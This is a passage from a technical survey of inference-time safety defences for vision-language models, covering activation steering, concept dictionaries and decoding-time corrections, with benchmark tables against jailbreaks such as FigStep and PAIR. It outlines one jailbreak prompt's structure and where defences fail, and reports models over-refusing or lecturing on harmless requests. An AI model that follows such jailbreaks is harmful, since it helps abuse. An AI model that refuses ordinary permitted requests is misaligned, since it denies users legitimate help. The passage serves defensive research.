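The audit's CMRM-like direction trails on most models, but this doesn't show that CMRM itself performs poorly, because the two methods compute their directions differently. The audit uses only typed requests, comparing those the model refused with those it answered. CMRM compares text-only requests with the same requests plus a meaningless image. The CMRM-like direction is closer to those of VLM-Guard and MARS.

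The average image shift is the closest thing to CMRM in the audit, but it uses ordinary harmless pictures instead of meaningless ones, a plain average instead of PCA, and one layer instead of all of them. With those reservations, the comparison with random vectors is evidence for CMRM.

The ShiftDC-like direction has a similar problem. The audit computes it by subtracting the average shift caused by harmless images from the average shift caused by attack images. ShiftDC itself gets its safety direction from typed requests and uses a caption to decide how much to remove from each new request. The audit's version doesn't use captions, so we can't infer from its strong results on three models how well ShiftDC would do.

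Yin and colleagues left out VLM-Guard because its developers had not released the weights of a trained discriminator. But the VLM-Guard paper describes a singular value decomposition of hidden states, not a trained discriminator. Anyone with the model and a few dozen pairs of questions could compute VLM-Guard's directions, so a comparison that includes the real VLM-Guard, CMRM and ShiftDC is still worth making.

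### Choosing the layer

The best layer differs between models and between methods. In the audit's first run, removing the image shift worked better at later layers in all five models. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised the refusal rate by 6 percentage points at layer 8, 46 at layer 16 and 69 at layer 24. The run tested only three layers per model, which is too few to show where the effect peaks.

CMRM did best when it changed every layer. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 4.32% of VLSafe requests unsafely when CMRM changed all 32 layers, compared with 16.94% when it changed only layers 5 to 24. MARS, however, did worse when it steered every layer. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, fell from 36.5% to 18.0%, and Gemma-3-4B and Molmo2-8B refused less than 1% of unsafe images.

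The difference probably comes from how much each method changes. CMRM removes an offset that the image has already added at each layer. MARS adds a new shift, which accumulates if repeated at every layer.

MARS chooses its single layer using typed requests and the average state for randomly coloured pictures, so it needs no photographs labelled safe or unsafe. For every layer, it measures three things:

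- Whether a second set of requests gives a similar refusal direction.
- How often a new request lies closer to the average of its own group than to the other.
- How far harmless requests stay from the border.

The procedure rescales the three scores to the same range, adds them up and picks the layer with the highest total. This is sensible and takes little compute, but the chosen layer should then be tested on real images, since the drop in Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy happened at a layer the procedure had chosen.

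Each model also needs its own direction. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B both have hidden states of 5,120 numbers, so Yin and colleagues could try each model's image direction in the other. The two directions were almost at right angles, and neither made the other model refuse more often. Computing a new direction took 50 to 97 requests with harmless images and a few minutes on one processor.

### Choosing the strength

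Refusal rates alone can't show when steering has gone too far, because they often keep rising past that point. The audit tested several steering strengths at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. A strength of 1 means subtracting a vector as long as the shift that a harmless image causes for that request.

| Strength | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 0.725 |

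The rate climbs from 0.325 to 0.575 between strengths of 1 and 1.5, where Yin and colleagues describe a plateau, and it is still rising at 2. Someone choosing by this table alone would pick the strongest setting and might end up with a model that refuses everything.

The CMRM paper shows that too strong a shift can make a model's replies unhelpful. Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to use skis to hurt people on a slope. With the shared vector at strength 1, the model gave advice on skiing responsibly, but at strength 2 it replied, "I am not sure about something". With a vector computed for each request, the model declined and explained why at strength 0.7, but at strength 1 it apologised and said it didn't understand.

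Confused replies like these are one sign that the steering is too strong. Other signs are refusals of harmless requests, lower accuracy on questions about pictures, and general safety advice that ignores what the user asked. Steering too strongly can also make the model less safe. When D'Incà and colleagues strengthened the text-only refusal direction in Gemma-3-4B without the corrections that MARS adds, the model was already becoming less safe at strength 2.

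A builder can look for these signs by raising the strength in small steps on three sets of requests: harmful ones, harmless ones that look similar, and ordinary questions that need the picture. The same tests should be run with a random vector of the same length, to show how much of any change comes simply from disturbing the hidden states. Someone also has to read the answers, because a search for refusal phrases can mislead. The apology about the skis contains nothing harmful and opens with "I'm sorry", so the search would count the model as safer when it has only lost track of the request.

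## Steering with concepts a person can name

Two methods from 2026 replace the unlabelled directions described in the previous section with named concepts. DACO (Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control) removes harmful concepts from hidden states, while Risk Awareness Injection adds words for danger to visual tokens. In principle, an operator could read a log of which concepts the method found and how much of each it removed or added. If a hospital's assistant kept reacting badly to "blood", the hospital could then take that concept off the list.

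### A hidden state as a sum of concepts

DACO splits a hidden state into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the state into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has a dictionary with one direction, called an entry, for each coefficient. It multiplies each entry by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training teaches the network to rebuild the state as closely as it can from only a few entries.

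Take an invented dictionary with three entries: "weapon" is (1, 0, 0), "workbench" is (0, 1, 0) and "repair" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). A photo of a pistol on a workbench, with a question about fixing it, might produce this state:

3 × weapon + 2 × workbench + 1 × repair = (3, 2.6, 0.8)

The coefficients show each concept separately, whereas the raw number 2.6 mixes "workbench" and "repair". Halving the weapon coefficient changes the raw numbers to (1.5, 2.6, 0.8), and removing it changes them to (0, 2.6, 0.8). Both edits leave the other two concepts unchanged. The log would record the removal as "weapon: 3 → 0".

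### How DACO builds its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder normally learns its entries without names, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, start from the names:

1. They take 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.
2. For each concept, they search CC-3M, a large collection of captioned images, for good examples. CLIP scores how well the concept's name matches the image and how well it matches the caption.
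3. They run the vision-language model on the 50 best examples and on 50 poor ones, and subtract the average last-token state of the second group from that of the first. The result is the concept's direction. They repeat this for layers 15 to 19.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rates each concept as desirable or undesirable.
5. They train a sparse autoencoder for each layer on hidden states from CC-3M, using the concept directions as its starting entries.
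6. They label the trained entries automatically.

Step 2 combines the two CLIP scores so that both have to be high:

distance = √(−ln(image match × caption match))

An example with matches of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one with two matches of 0.5, but its distance is 1.55 rather than 1.18. The search therefore ranks the second example higher, because its picture and caption agree.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the autoencoder has 14,336 entries and uses 64 at a time. There are fewer entries than concepts, so more than 1,300 concepts can't have their own. The entries also move during training, so step 6 is necessary. DACO averages the directions of the top-ranked undesirable concepts, does the same for the desirable ones, and compares every entry with the two averages. An entry within a cosine distance of 0.11 of one average joins that group. DACO leaves the other entries alone.

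This labelling weakens the link between an entry's name and how DACO treats it. An operator who looks up an entry sees the nearest concept in the dictionary, perhaps "violence", but DACO edits the entry because it is close to a group average. If cosine distance means 1 minus cosine similarity, as it usually does, every entry in a group has a similarity of at least 0.89 with the group's average, so any two entries in the group have a similarity of at least 0.58. The entries that DACO edits are therefore much more similar to each other than the three in the pistol example, and removing several of them is close to steering along one averaged direction.

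### Removing one group and adding the other

While the model writes the first 50 tokens of its answer, DACO changes the hidden state at each of the five layers:

new h = h − (sum of coefficient × entry, over undesirable entries) + 0.7 × (sum of desirable entries)

The first sum depends on the request and removes only what the encoder found in the state. The second is the same for every request, harmful or not. If "courtesy" were a desirable entry, DACO would add 0.7 of it to both the pistol state and the state for a question about the weather. A log of removed concepts would not show these additions.

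DACO applies both changes to the original hidden state, not to the autoencoder's reconstruction, so it leaves untouched whatever the reconstruction misses. At the layers Luo and colleagues list, the reconstruction captures about 89% to 90% of the variation in hidden states.

### What DACO achieves

Luo and colleagues compared DACO with three alternatives. Prompting adds a written safety instruction. ActAdd adds the ten most desirable concept directions and subtracts the ten most undesirable ones, all at a fixed strength. MOP (Multimodal Oblique Projection) writes each state as a sum of a few named concept directions without using the autoencoder, then removes the undesirable ones.

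In each cell below, the first number is safety on JailBreakV-28K and the second is percentage accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. The safety number is the average score from a judge model, Qwen3Guard, which gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a controversial one and 0 for an unsafe one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
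| None | 0.543 / 54.6 | 0.203 / 34.6 | 0.649 / 66.3 |
| Prompting | 0.622 / 51.6 | 0.310 / 32.8 | 0.755 / 62.9 |
| ActAdd | 0.675 / 44.1 | 0.559 / 29.2 | 0.847 / 53.2 |
| MOP | 0.752 / 49.6 | 0.690 / 32.6 | 0.926 / 59.5 |
| DACO | 0.841 / 52.1 | 0.803 / 33.1 | 0.970 / 62.0 |

DACO is the safest method for all three models. On MM-SafetyBench it scores at least 0.98 with the same judge. It lowers MMMU accuracy by 1.5 to 4.3 points, about as much as the written instruction does. ActAdd might have kept more of its accuracy at a lower steering strength, so the comparison with it is less informative than it appears.

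MOP is the more readable of the two best methods. Its dictionary consists of the original concept directions, so each name refers to the exact direction that MOP removes. A builder who wants exact names would have to accept safety scores 0.04 to 0.11 lower in this table.

The unprotected model refused 9% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. It refused 11% with DACO, 18% with ActAdd and 22% with the written instruction. One request was for an advert for a family beach holiday, with a picture that contained cigarettes. The model lectured about smoking when steered with ActAdd, while with DACO it opened with a sentence on the harms of smoking and then wrote the advert.

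In another example, a jailbreak prompt told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse first, then announce that it would break the rules and explain how to make a fake version of a well-known brand's website. The unprotected model did so. With DACO, the model still made the announcement, but then explained that such a site is illegal and suggested building a genuine one. DACO seems to have changed the content of the answer more than whether the model refused.

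### Adding risk words to the picture

In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make danger easier for the model to detect, which is the opposite of DACO's first step. They argue that a picture dilutes the signs of risk that a language model would detect in text. In Qwen2-VL, they found that visual tokens were less similar to words for harm when an attack succeeded than when it failed.

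Their method uses nine words: violence, illegal, sexual, hateful, cybercrime, misinfo, fraud, self-harm and weapons. It takes each word's embedding from the model's own vocabulary, so it needs no training. Before the first layer, it compares every visual token v with every word u. Wherever the cosine similarity s is above a threshold, it adds the word to the token:

new v = v + s × (u / length of u)

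Suppose a token has a similarity of 0.08 with "fraud" and falls below the threshold for the other eight words. The method adds a "fraud" vector of length 0.08. If the token has length 1, its similarity with "fraud" roughly doubles, to 0.16. If it has length 10, the similarity rises only to 0.088. The same formula can therefore have very different effects in two models whose visual tokens differ in length, so a builder should measure that length first.

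Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough in Qwen2-VL-7B. Changing more tokens, or changing them at a deeper layer, added little safety and made the model worse at perceiving images.

On six categories of MM-SafetyBench, attack success for Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 49.38% to 4.71%. It remained highest, at 18.35%, for pornographic images with text underneath. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average attack success fell from 33.14% to 4.39%, and a list of only four words reduced it to 7.60%. Scores on MM-Vet dropped by at most 0.4 points across three models.

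The comparison with other defences on this test set is unreliable. In each category and for each type of image, a rival method's result is the undefended rate multiplied by a constant: 0.90 for CoCA, 0.92 for ECSO, 0.45 for AdaShield and 0.30 for ShiftDC. Separate experiments would not produce such a regular pattern. The results for Risk Awareness Injection on DeepSeek-VL-7B follow the same pattern, with a constant of 0.153. Its results on Qwen2-VL-7B are better evidence, because they don't follow the pattern and all 18 correspond to whole numbers of test cases.

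Part of the effect may also come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues gave all their models a long system prompt listing six kinds of unsafe content to refuse. If the undefended models had the same prompt, the improvement came from the added vectors. A builder should still test the prompt alone, since a strongly worded instruction sometimes worked better than every steering vector in the audit described earlier.

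An operator can see which tokens the method changed, which words it added and how strongly. But these choices, like ETA's image score, depend only on the picture, not the request. The method would probably add nothing for the spoiled dish, because none of the nine words relates to food or illness.

### Does the name describe the effect?

The main objection to steering by name is that people usually name an entry after the inputs that activate it. An operator can then tell from the name when the entry is active, but not how changing it will affect the answer. This objection applies to all methods of this kind, and the best evidence for it comes from text-only language models.

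Researchers normally check the name given to a sparse-autoencoder feature by steering that one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, instead tried a grid of strengths on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered single features, several features at once and random directions.

One entry in Qwen3-1.7B was active when the model produced the disclaimer that, as an AI, it had no feelings. Researchers steered this entry while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and counted the answers that contained such a disclaimer.

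| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |

Strengthening a "disclaimer" entry at +500 made the model talk like a contemplative philosopher instead of adding disclaimers, as the name would suggest. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 were free of obvious verbal collapse. Gemma-2-2B is a clearer case because its text remained coherent. Weakening its disclaimer entry reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected, but the model also switched to speaking as "we" in every answer.

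Such clean switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked entries in Qwen3-1.7B and found no other coherent switch. They attribute this to the model's text already breaking down at the steering strengths that change its style.

A second result is more relevant to DACO, which removes many entries at once. It shows that an entry's name doesn't predict its effect in combination with others. Qwen3-1.7B could still write a recipe for tomato soup with any one of three entries (philosophy, disclaimers or wonder) suppressed. Suppressing all three at the same strength produced a garbled recipe with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients and quantities. A detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions distorted the state by the same amount. Suppressing five other sets of three entries never produced these codes, although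 it damaged the text in other ways.

Side effects also vary with the input. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered 300 entries in each of four language models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). For each entry, he measured whether steering it pushed the model's next-word scores in the same direction across texts, and how many other entries it disturbed later in the network.

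Duan could partly predict how steady an entry's effects would be and how much disturbance it would cause. The predictions used statistics that take little compute and can be gathered before any steering, such as how close the entry's neighbours are and which words it directly promotes. Choosing entries this way gave steadier effects and fewer disturbances in GPT-2-small, only steadier effects in Pythia-70M, and only fewer disturbances in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B the benefit was weak. A builder could use the procedure to screen a dictionary but would have to repeat it for each model. In GPT-2-small, close neighbours were the best predictor of trouble, and the entries that DACO edits have close neighbours by design, since each group is clustered around one average.

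### What DACO's own tests can answer

Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that their labels pick out the right entries. They checked whether concepts with similar ratings lie close together. Among the 1% of concepts that Qwen3-VL-32B rated most desirable, 72.3% had a nearest neighbour also in that group, against about 1% expected by chance. This supports labelling by closeness, but the result, like the names, is based on where the entries lie, not on what they do.

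A better test varies how close an entry must be to a group's average before DACO edits it. Loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.11 brought in more entries and made Qwen2.5-VL-7B safer. Loosening it further brought in less relevant entries, and both safety and MMMU accuracy fell. If the labels were unrelated to the effect, we would have no reason to expect the added entries to help at first and then do harm.

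DACO removes only as much of a concept as the encoder finds, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a fixed amount in the grid experiment. In their tomato soup case, the combined change was about 60% as long as a typical hidden state. DACO's scores for fluent text and for MMMU show no similar collapse.

These results support the two groups as a whole much more than they support the name of any single entry. For one harmful request about economic harm, the nine most active entries lay nearest to concepts such as "criminal record", "aggressiveness" and "trial", but also "franchise", "quotation" and "capitalization". Luo and colleagues print three attacks, covering economic harm, unlicensed advice and violence, and the "aggressiveness" entry was among the most active in all of them. It may respond to the wording of jailbreaks in general.

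A builder could test a name by removing its entry and checking whether the answers lose that concept and little else. Removing the same number of randomly chosen entries would show how much of DACO's benefit depends on the labels. The builder could also name entries after the words they make more likely. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite earlier work showing that such names describe an entry's effect better than names based on its inputs.

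### Do dictionaries learned from text work on images?

Researchers have already trained and labelled large dictionaries for several language models, and reusing them for images would save a lot of work. DACO instead trains on the vision-language model's own states. When Luo and colleagues collected their concept examples from text alone, one of their safety scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 0.903 to 0.848 and its MMMU accuracy from 52.1% to 49.0%.

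Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that text dictionaries don't reliably carry over to visual tokens without changes. In Gemma-2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, visual tokens fitted the dictionary poorly in the early layers and came close to text only near the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, they never came close to text. This is a reason for caution about Risk Awareness Injection, which compares visual tokens with words before the first layer.

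Their solution, VISTA, retrains the connector between the image encoder and the language model. It adds a penalty for visual tokens that the text dictionary can't rebuild:

training loss = error in the written answer + error in rebuilding the visual tokens

With this change, visual tokens fitted the dictionary from the first layer in all three models. For Gemma-2-2B with the image encoder DINOv2, the dictionary's labels described something visible in the picture about three times as often. VISTA doesn't change the language model or the encoder, but it trains new weights for the connector, so it isn't purely an inference-time method.

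Kravets and colleagues then tested whether the labels had the expected effect. In 100 photographs, they subtracted an object's entry from the visual tokens that covered it, or added the entry for a different object. A judge model gave 2 points if the description changed as intended and was otherwise accurate, 1 if it changed as intended but also contained invented details, and 0 if the change failed. With DINOv2, VISTA averaged 1.43 for removal and 1.46 for replacement. Without the retraining, the same procedure scored 0.22 and 0.06.

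For visible objects, a concept's label can predict the effect of steering with it fairly well. The main tests involve cats and sandwiches and include no safety benchmark. In one example, though, adding "danger" to the part of a photo that showed a dog made the model say the dog was not safe to approach.

How accurately a label can be matched to part of an image also depends on the image encoder. The visual token that responded most strongly to an object's label lay on that object 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, but 20.1% of the time with CLIP, which many vision-language models use. A safeguard that highlights the "dangerous" part of a picture could therefore point an operator to the wrong place.

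A model's answer does not show that a concept has been removed. When Kravets and colleagues subtracted "cat" from a photo of a cat on a couch, the model described a person sitting there instead. If DACO treated an entry for decay as undesirable and removed it from the spoiled dish, the model might describe fresh food and explain how to serve it.

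## Correcting the answer while it is being written

A safeguard that acts before the model writes its first word can judge only the image and the request, but some answers turn harmful later. Some open with a refusal first, like the "However" answers that Ding and colleagues found. Others turn harmful gradually. In an example from *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly describes a picture of a nuclear explosion, suggests that the request for manufacturing details may be for research, and starts to supply them. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one run and harmful help on the next.

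A model can also detect danger too late. In *The Safety Reminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested two safety-trained open models and found that allowing longer answers moved signs of refusal towards the end of the text. They suggest that as a model writes about an image, it puts the image's content into words, where it can detect harm more easily. Some of the late warnings may only be routine disclaimers. But if the explanation is right, a half-written answer gives a safeguard evidence that did not exist during prefill.

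Immune and a decoding method called SafeSteer change how the model picks each word. SafeRI switches on a correction when it detects risk, and ResponseGuard is a separate model that can cut the answer off.

### Immune: better odds for safer words

Immune raises the probability of words that lead to safe answers. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Immune*, look for the next-token probabilities that maximise:

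expected safety value − α × KL(new probabilities, original probabilities)

The safety value of a token is the average score that a reward model would give to the finished answers if the model continued from that token. KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones, and it is 0 when they are the same. The solution is:

new probability of a token = original probability × e^(safety value / α) / Z

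Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "First" a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, and their safety values are −1 and 2. With α = 1, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.69. With α = 3, which keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, it rises only to 0.23.

Ghosal and colleagues set α to 1 and apply the formula to ten candidate tokens at every step, using a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Generating full continuations for all ten would take far longer than the running times they report, so their implementation must estimate the safety value with less computation.

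The table shows attack success rates in percent, before and after adding Immune. Ghosal and colleagues sampled three answers to each request and counted an attack as successful if a judge model classified any of them as harmful.

| Model | JailBreakV-28K | MM-SafetyBench (six categories) | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.39 → 2.10 | 53.85 → 3.51 | 58.58 → 4.23 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 60.27 → 2.45 | 47.94 → 3.94 | 14.68 → 1.21 |
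| MiniGPT-4-7B | 67.15 → 18.34 | 23.04 → 11.03 | 11.95 → 4.43 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 70.62 → 32.94 | 23.97 → 14.24 | 21.17 → 9.48 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat-7B | 22.99 → 8.58 | – | 24.01 → 3.23 |

Immune works much better on the LLaVA models than on MiniGPT-4. On MiniGPT-4-7B, attacks that combined a logic-based prompt with an image of random noise still succeeded 44.59% of the time with Immune, compared with 22.97% with CoCA, another method that adjusts word probabilities. Immune reduces usefulness only slightly in these tests, lowering the MM-Vet score from 34.07 to 33.75. AdaShield, which adds a written defence to the request, lowered it to 27.25.

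The paper also derives an upper limit on how much an attacker can reduce safety. The limit grows as the attacker's prompts become less like ordinary ones, and it is infinite if the attacker never uses some of the ordinary prompts. Because the limit is also based on the reward model's score, it offers little assurance against unusual attacks or those that exploit errors in the reward model. Ghosal and colleagues did not test attacks designed with Immune in mind.

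Immune did worse on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. When Ma and colleagues adapted it to that model, the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful written instructions, fell from 99.62% to 77.88%. They built this version as a comparison for their own method, so better tuning might help. But the model already refused nearly all of these instructions without Immune, and changing the odds of every word may have turned some of those refusals into unsafe answers.

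### SafeSteer: choosing among the likeliest words

The decoding method called SafeSteer dates from May 2026 and is different from the SafeSteer that steers within a subspace of hidden states. Zeng and colleagues train a probe on hidden states from the end of prefill to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then use it as the model writes:

1. Take the model's likeliest next tokens. The team tried lists of 5 to 20.
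2. Run each candidate through the model to get its hidden state.
3. Score each hidden state with the probe.
4. Pick a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance.

After a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal score higher than tokens that comply, so the correction should choose high-scoring tokens, even though a high score normally means that a request looks harmful. A plausible reason is that the hidden state behind a refusal carries a clearer sign of the harm. Choosing the lowest-scoring tokens would push the model towards complying.

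Once a token is on the list, the formula does not use the probability the model originally gave it. Two candidates with scores of 3 and 1 have an 88% and a 12% chance of being chosen, whatever their original probabilities. Immune keeps those probabilities in its formula.

SafeSteer also adds a vector at the end of prefill when it classifies the request as harmful. The vector is meant to make harmful pictures register as strongly as harmful text. It equals the average state for harmful pictures minus the average state for harmful text with a blank image. The printed formula adds this vector, which would move the state further from the one for harmful text. As with CMRM, anyone implementing the method should check the sign.

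The figures below are percentages, except for MM-Vet, and show results before and after adding SafeSteer.

| Model | Attack success, FigStep | Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | Harmless VLGuard requests refused | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.80 → 23.40 | 37.62 → 30.37 | 15.77 → 13.98 | 31.0 → 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.20 → 1.80 | 15.13 → 1.75 | 21.33 → 15.41 | 57.5 → 52.2 |
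| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.60 → 0.60 | 2.73 → 0.69 | 22.22 → 11.29 | 46.6 → 56.0 |

The paper calls 33.4% its average improvement, but that figure is the largest single drop, on FigStep with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Zeng and colleagues used 200 MM-Vet questions as the harmless examples in their preliminary work on the probe. If they trained the final probe on those questions too, MM-Vet is a lenient test of how SafeSteer affects answers to ordinary questions.

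SafeSteer can choose a safe word only if one is among the model's likeliest next tokens. Suppose the top five are "Sure", "Here", "To", "First" and "The". None of them begins a refusal, so SafeSteer picks the one with the best score and waits for a better choice at a later step. Zeng and colleagues say the correction is then gradual, but they also found that the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers separate clearly only in the first few steps and blur together later. The probe therefore picks out a safe word less reliably the later it appears.

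This may explain the small gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the least safe of the three models. ECSO, which answers from a caption, did better with that model on MM-SafetyBench, at 26.59%. Immune also depends on the model's own candidates, since it chooses from only ten tokens. Extending SafeSteer's probe to as many as 20 steps added little safety. SafeSteer mainly makes the opening of an answer safer and would probably miss an answer that turns harmful after "However".

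### SafeRI: recognising risk, then stepping in

SafeRI monitors the whole answer but changes it only when it detects risk. Its recogniser is a linear probe on the last token's state in the final layer. Its correction is a LoRA adapter, a small set of trained weights that can be added to the model's own or left out. Unlike Immune, SafeRI requires training, but only for the adapter and the probe, so the model's original weights stay unchanged.

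Ma and colleagues made the training examples from SPA-VL. They cut each harmful answer just before its first clearly risky word, then added a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The recogniser learns to identify the cut point, and the adapter learns to write what follows it. Cutting too early would teach SafeRI to interrupt harmless answers, while cutting too late would let some harmful text through.

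The gate opens when the recogniser's risk score exceeds 0.8. By then the model has already computed its scores for the next token, so the correction begins one token later and lasts for eight tokens. If the risk score exceeds 0.8 while the model is choosing token 20, the adapter affects tokens 21 to 28. If it exceeds 0.8 again at token 25, the correction extends to token 33. Otherwise, the gate closes after token 28 and the original model continues without the adapter.

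Ma and colleagues sorted the first activation in each answer by its cause:

- **Input-induced:** the request is clearly harmful or tries to get round the model's safety training.
- **Unsafe drift:** the text just before the activation has started to turn harmful.
- **Self-drift:** the request isn't clearly unsafe, but the model introduces harmful content.
- **False activation:** the text around the trigger is harmless.

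Most activations were input-induced, and 3.87% to 7.95% were false. The test sets contain mostly risky requests, which explains this pattern but also means they include few examples of the drift SafeRI is meant to catch.

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues checked whether the recogniser responds to the answer or only to the request. They paired each request from XSTest, a set of written prompts, with one safe and one unsafe opening of an answer. With Qwen3.5-9B, the recogniser caught 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. Since there were equal numbers of safe and unsafe openings, it must have flagged about 12% of the safe ones. The result shows that the recogniser responds to the answer, but it doesn't show that the recogniser can detect a danger visible only in a picture.

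SafeRI did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. With up to ten attempts, attack success on Qwen3.5-9B fell from 25.31% to 24.06%.

### Gated or constant intervention?

Intervening constantly can turn ordinary answers into refusals. Tang and colleagues insert a "soft prompt", a set of learned vectors, into the answer to steer the model toward safety. They noticed that the model often followed the soft prompt with "I" or "As" and then refused, even when the request was harmless. They therefore added a detector that checks the model's hidden state every few tokens and inserts the soft prompt only when it detects danger.

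Ma and colleagues measured the difference by testing the SafeRI adapter both gated and always on. Each cell below gives the scores with no safeguard, with the gated adapter and with the always-on adapter. Higher scores are better. XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, so refusing them lowers the score. The MSSBench score averages results on safe and unsafe scenes from its chat half, so a model that always helps gets 50. General ability is the average of three tests of image understanding.

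| Model | Safe answers, SPA-VL | XSTest | MSSBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 95.47 / 99.25 / 100 | 90.50 / 90.50 / 81.33 | 52.33 / 56.92 / 66.12 | 67.85 / 67.64 / 60.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.60 / 99.25 / 100 | 90.22 / 89.00 / 79.78 | 53.52 / 54.25 / 59.54 | 66.32 / 64.85 / 57.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 96.98 / 98.11 / 100 | 87.78 / 89.50 / 69.33 | 52.70 / 54.08 / 54.08 | 61.05 / 62.21 / 44.82 |
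| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 89.06 / 92.08 / 95.47 | 89.56 / 85.50 / 81.10 | 52.45 / 54.84 / 59.25 | 59.45 / 58.93 / 54.84 |

The gate lets through more unsafe answers than keeping the adapter always on. On 265 harmful SPA-VL requests, Qwen3.5-9B gave 12 unsafe answers without a safeguard, 2 with the gate and none with the adapter always on. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision gave 29, 21 and 12, so most of its unsafe answers remained with the gate.

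In return, the gate preserves much more of the model's general ability. Leaving the adapter on lowered average scores by 4.6 to 16.2 points, while the gated version stayed within 1.5 points of the original model. Some individual benchmarks changed more. With the gate, Qwen3.5-2B lost 4.6 points on MM-Vet but gained 9 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test where a safety adapter should rarely need to switch on.

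The comparison may exaggerate the drawbacks of constant intervention, because the adapter learned only from answers that were about to turn harmful, and constant intervention also applies it to ordinary answers. Constant intervention can be gentler in Immune, because when all ten candidates are equally safe, their safety values cancel out and the original probabilities don't change. Even so, Ma and colleagues' version of Immune lowered Qwen3.5-9B's general ability by 6 points.

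On MSSBench, where danger depends on the scene, constant intervention did better than gated intervention on three models and tied on the fourth. The score also counts safe scenes, so refusing everything would not explain the gain. The gate seems to stay closed on many everyday hazards that the adapter could have helped with.

SafeRI's settings also need careful tuning. With a threshold of 0.7, Qwen3.5-9B did 0.45 points worse on average across five safety and usefulness tests than it did with no safeguard, but with a threshold of 0.8 it did 1.46 points better. Extending the correction from eight tokens to twelve eliminated the safety gain. Ma and colleagues chose both settings using the same benchmarks on which they report their results, so the gains will probably be somewhat smaller on new requests.

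### ResponseGuard: a second model reads along

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a guardrail built from a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. After each sentence of the assistant's answer, it processes the request, the image and the answer so far in a single pass. It stops the answer if the probability of harm reaches a threshold, but does not change the wording.

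The guard turns its input into one vector and compares it with two learned reference vectors for safe content and four for harmful content. In the simplest case, where the similarity is 0.6 with every harmful reference and 0.4 with every safe one, the calculation is:

(0.6 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 1, which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 0.73

The 0.2 in the denominator is a fixed setting that controls how sharply the probability responds to a difference.

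Na compared ResponseGuard with GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The figures are F1 scores, so higher is better.

| What the guard judges | ResponseGuard | GuardReasoner-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, all tests | 77.31 | 76.56 |
| Answers, text only | 79.71 | 78.83 |
| Answers with images (SPA-VL) | 71.60 | 71.19 |
| Requests, all tests | 75.91 | 78.71 |
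| Requests, text only | 77.76 | 78.74 |
| Requests with images (SPA-VL) | 82.41 | 86.47 |
| Harmful images (HarmImg) | 65.52 | 70.93 |

The two guards score almost the same on answers, but five of the six answer tests contain only text, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well ResponseGuard handles images. Its lowest score in the table is on HarmImg, where the harm is only in the image. About a third of its alarms were false on the image tests, compared with less than a fifth on text.

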